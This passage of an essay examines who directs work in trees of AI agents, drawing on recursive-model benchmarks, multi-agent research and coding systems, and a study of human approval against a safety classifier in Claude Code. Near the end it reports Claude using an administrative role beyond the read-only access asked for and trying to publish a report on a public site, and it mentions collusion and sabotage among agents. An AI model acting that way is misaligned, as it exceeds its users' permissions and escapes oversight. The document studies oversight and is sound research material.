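| Maximum depth | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
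| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Extra levels helped GPT-5 but mostly hurt Qwen3-Coder. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread to the subcalls when those also write code. The root gets the same short extracts however many levels there are, so whether another level helps depends largely on nodes whose work isn't shown to the root.

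Some of the direction can also come from outside the tree. On the mathematics problems in LongCoT-Mini, a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 alone solved 26 percent. When it could use subcalls and decided for itself how to divide the problems, it solved only 5.6 percent. With hints from the researchers on how to divide them, it solved 32 percent, so the researchers deserve some of the credit for that result.

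Later work builds the same separation into the definition of the model. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the parent pauses while the same model works on a new prompt as its child, then resumes with the child's answer added to its own text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack of contexts in which the model reads only the active one. The child's intermediate steps don't reach the parent, even though a complete record of the computation can exist.

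### What a short instruction leaves open

Companies use the same basic arrangement in their products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent plans a search and creates subagents that look in several places at once. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal tests. For example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which the single agent failed to do.

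That score is weak evidence of who directed the work, but the early failures are more informative. At first the lead could give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". This doesn't specify which shortage, years or industries to cover, or for what purpose, so every subagent that receives it has to choose. According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, agents without detailed task descriptions duplicate work, leave gaps or fail to find the information they need. The remedy was to have the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

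Gaps and duplicates are fairly easy to notice, but a shared misreading may not be. If three subagents all took the question to be about the wrong shortage, the lead would get three reports that agreed with each other.

The lead also reads much less than its subagents do, and they decide what is important enough to pass on. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic describes search as compression, in which each subagent explores part of the subject and condenses "the most important tokens" for the lead.

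UT Austin's lecture slides *Orchestration patterns* show how much a better instruction can fix. The vague example asks an agent to research subagents and "tell me what matters". The better one asks for the measured costs of agent teams, drawn from official Anthropic sources, in at most five claims, each with a web address and the exact supporting passage. The lead agent can look up those passages, which makes them hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense. But the subagent still chooses which claims to report, and the lead can't look up the ones it never receives.

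Too little structure can also affect which work gets done. Cursor's *Self driving codebases* describes a group of coding agents with no assigned roles. None took on big, complex tasks, and they tended to make small, safe changes that avoided conflict with the others. Presumably no one had asked them to work this way, but it shaped the whole project until the company added a planner to lay out the approach and the deliverables.

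Experiments with groups of Claude agents have produced worse failures than poor coverage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) sorts the failures into coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. A more detailed task description might prevent a coordination failure, but whether it would prevent sabotage is less clear. Anthropic also observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tool calls with well-defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

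The trees that work well seem to be the ones where agents treat each other as tools, but this doesn't establish that subcalls are only tools. An accountant still has her own intentions when her manager treats her as a calculator. A well-defined output format can also leave the content open, as the request for five claims did. Engineers can learn from logs and prompts how much the lead specified and how much it read. Whether a subagent intended anything depends on what an intention is, which engineers don't have to decide to build these systems.

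### A thousand agents and a proof checker

The largest of these teams had very little guidance on how to do its work. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, asked 1,000 AI agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can verify. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were its helpers. They received:

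- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it
- the definitions that those statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- 47 lemmas that an earlier project had already proved.

The prompt instructed the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. It gave no other instructions on how to prove the theorem or organise the team. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and completed the proof in 28.7 hours.

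The earlier project's proof had about 13 million lines, and this one was one-seventh as long. At nearly 1.9 million lines, it was still probably far more than the lead could keep in view at once. But the lead didn't need to read it, because a grader checked the proofs in Lean. The statements to be proved fixed exactly what would count as success, so helpers could choose their own routes without making a false proof acceptable.

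This direction from above was very effective, but most of it came from the researchers who chose the statements and the checker, not from the lead. It also covered only what the statements specified, so two proofs of the same theorem can both pass even if one is seven times as long as the other. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* acknowledges that the earlier proof, which passed, is not in a form that Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, would accept.

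In that earlier run, the agents also had more control over the statements. People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The agents worked out which intermediate theorems to prove, and the finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma another had rated as a few days' work depended on a theorem the project had rated at months, so the agents corrected the mistake without the person at the top having to notice it.

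Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, relied on a looser test. He had 16 agents work without active human intervention to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they wrote 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Building Linux is a demanding test of whether a compiler works, but it does little to show whether the compiler also does something else, which was Yudkowsky's worry about the program that solves Rubik's Cubes.

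The town has no test of either kind for the price of harm to a child. Lean could confirm that waiting is better if that price is 20,000 dollars, but someone would have to supply the price.

### What approval catches

When there is no automatic test, the usual safeguard is a person's approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before running a command. The user is then like a root who can reject any command they don't like.

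Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands when Claude Code asks for permission. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what was described to them as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. An automatic classifier, which Claude Code can use instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

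| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent, so they would have added little as a second check. If each reviewer has an independent 13.6 percent chance of catching a dangerous command, it takes five reviewers for a slightly better than even chance that at least one catches it, and 21 for a 95 percent chance.

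These testers didn't face the obstacles that make a large tree hard to check, since the command was clearly dangerous and directly in front of them rather than three levels down. They had formal authority over it but mostly failed to use it. Inattention seems to have been part of the problem, since they caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

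The figure may not be exactly the same in ordinary work. The testers weren't using their own code, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The comparison includes only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product.

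In real use, among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and the company didn't randomly assign users to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Even with these limits, the experiment is evidence against treating sign-off as direction. If a person's aims guide what an agent does, the person should usually respond differently to a command that serves those aims than to one that goes against them. Most testers gave both the same response. Their approval let the command through, but it was poor evidence that they wanted its effects.

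People direct plans more actively than individual commands. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Approving the prompts may often be reasonable, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic's economic research found a similar division of labour when it used a classifier to attribute the meaningful decisions in coding sessions to Claude or the user. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

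This is a sensible way to direct an agent if the choices that matter appear in the plan, but in the town's case they might not. The plan would probably include "estimate the net benefit of acting now", and a council member who cared a lot about children's health could approve that without hesitation, because the value assigned to the harm would look like a detail of execution.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, users automatically approve everything in roughly 20 percent of sessions at first, rising to over 40 percent as they gain experience. They also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns instead of 5. They may be keeping some control by watching for problems, though this works only for problems they can see.

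Replacing approval with a classifier gives more of the control to whoever writes the classifier's rules. Anthropic wrote the main ones, such as a ban on sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and organisations can add their own. The classifier also compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user what to do next, which gave the user back a decision Claude was about to make alone. It mainly blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.
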